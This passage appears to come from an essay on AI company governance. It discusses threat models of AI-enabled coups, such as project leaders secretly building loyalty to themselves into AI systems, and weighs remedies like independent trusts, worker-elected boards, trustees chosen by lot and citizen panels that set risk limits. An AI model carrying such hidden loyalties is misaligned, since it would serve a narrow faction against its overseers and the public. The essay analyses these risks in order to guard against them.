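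- The heads of an AI project secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems on which others come to depend.
- A few senior people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking.

Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of the most advanced AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, together with heads of state and military officials. The argument is about AI systems that outperform top human experts at the relevant tasks, and there are no past cases to test it against. But it reveals a weakness in how boards work. A chief executive now needs many employees' cooperation to abuse the company's technology. If AI did most of their work, a board could dismiss the chief executive without fearing a walkout, but a chief executive who controlled the AI systems could also ignore the board.

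Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable ones among several stakeholders, and increasing government oversight. An independent trust also offers some protection, because a chief executive would have to persuade or evade it. But if the trust has only four members, anyone who wants control of the company has very few people to win over. Spreading access more widely is also risky. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as powerful hacking abilities spread to more developers and eventually to open models, fewer people will need to work together to disrupt a country.

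Germany has long had a form of wider representation in companies with more than 2,000 employees. The workforce elects half of the supervisory board, and the chair, usually a stockholders' representative, can break ties. This would probably do less for the public at an AI company, where many employees own valuable stock. Elected officials could instead appoint some of the trustees, though they might choose political allies or use the seats to put pressure on the company. A company could also choose some trustees by lot, as courts choose jurors. These trustees would have fewer connections to the industry, but would need their own expert staff to avoid relying on management's briefings even more than the present trustees do.

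Giving every affected group a seat would soon make the board as large as those that did badly in the German study. Instead, a separate panel of citizens could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and a small board could apply that limit. OpenAI or Anthropic could start by asking such a panel to vote on the risk limits in the company's published safety framework.
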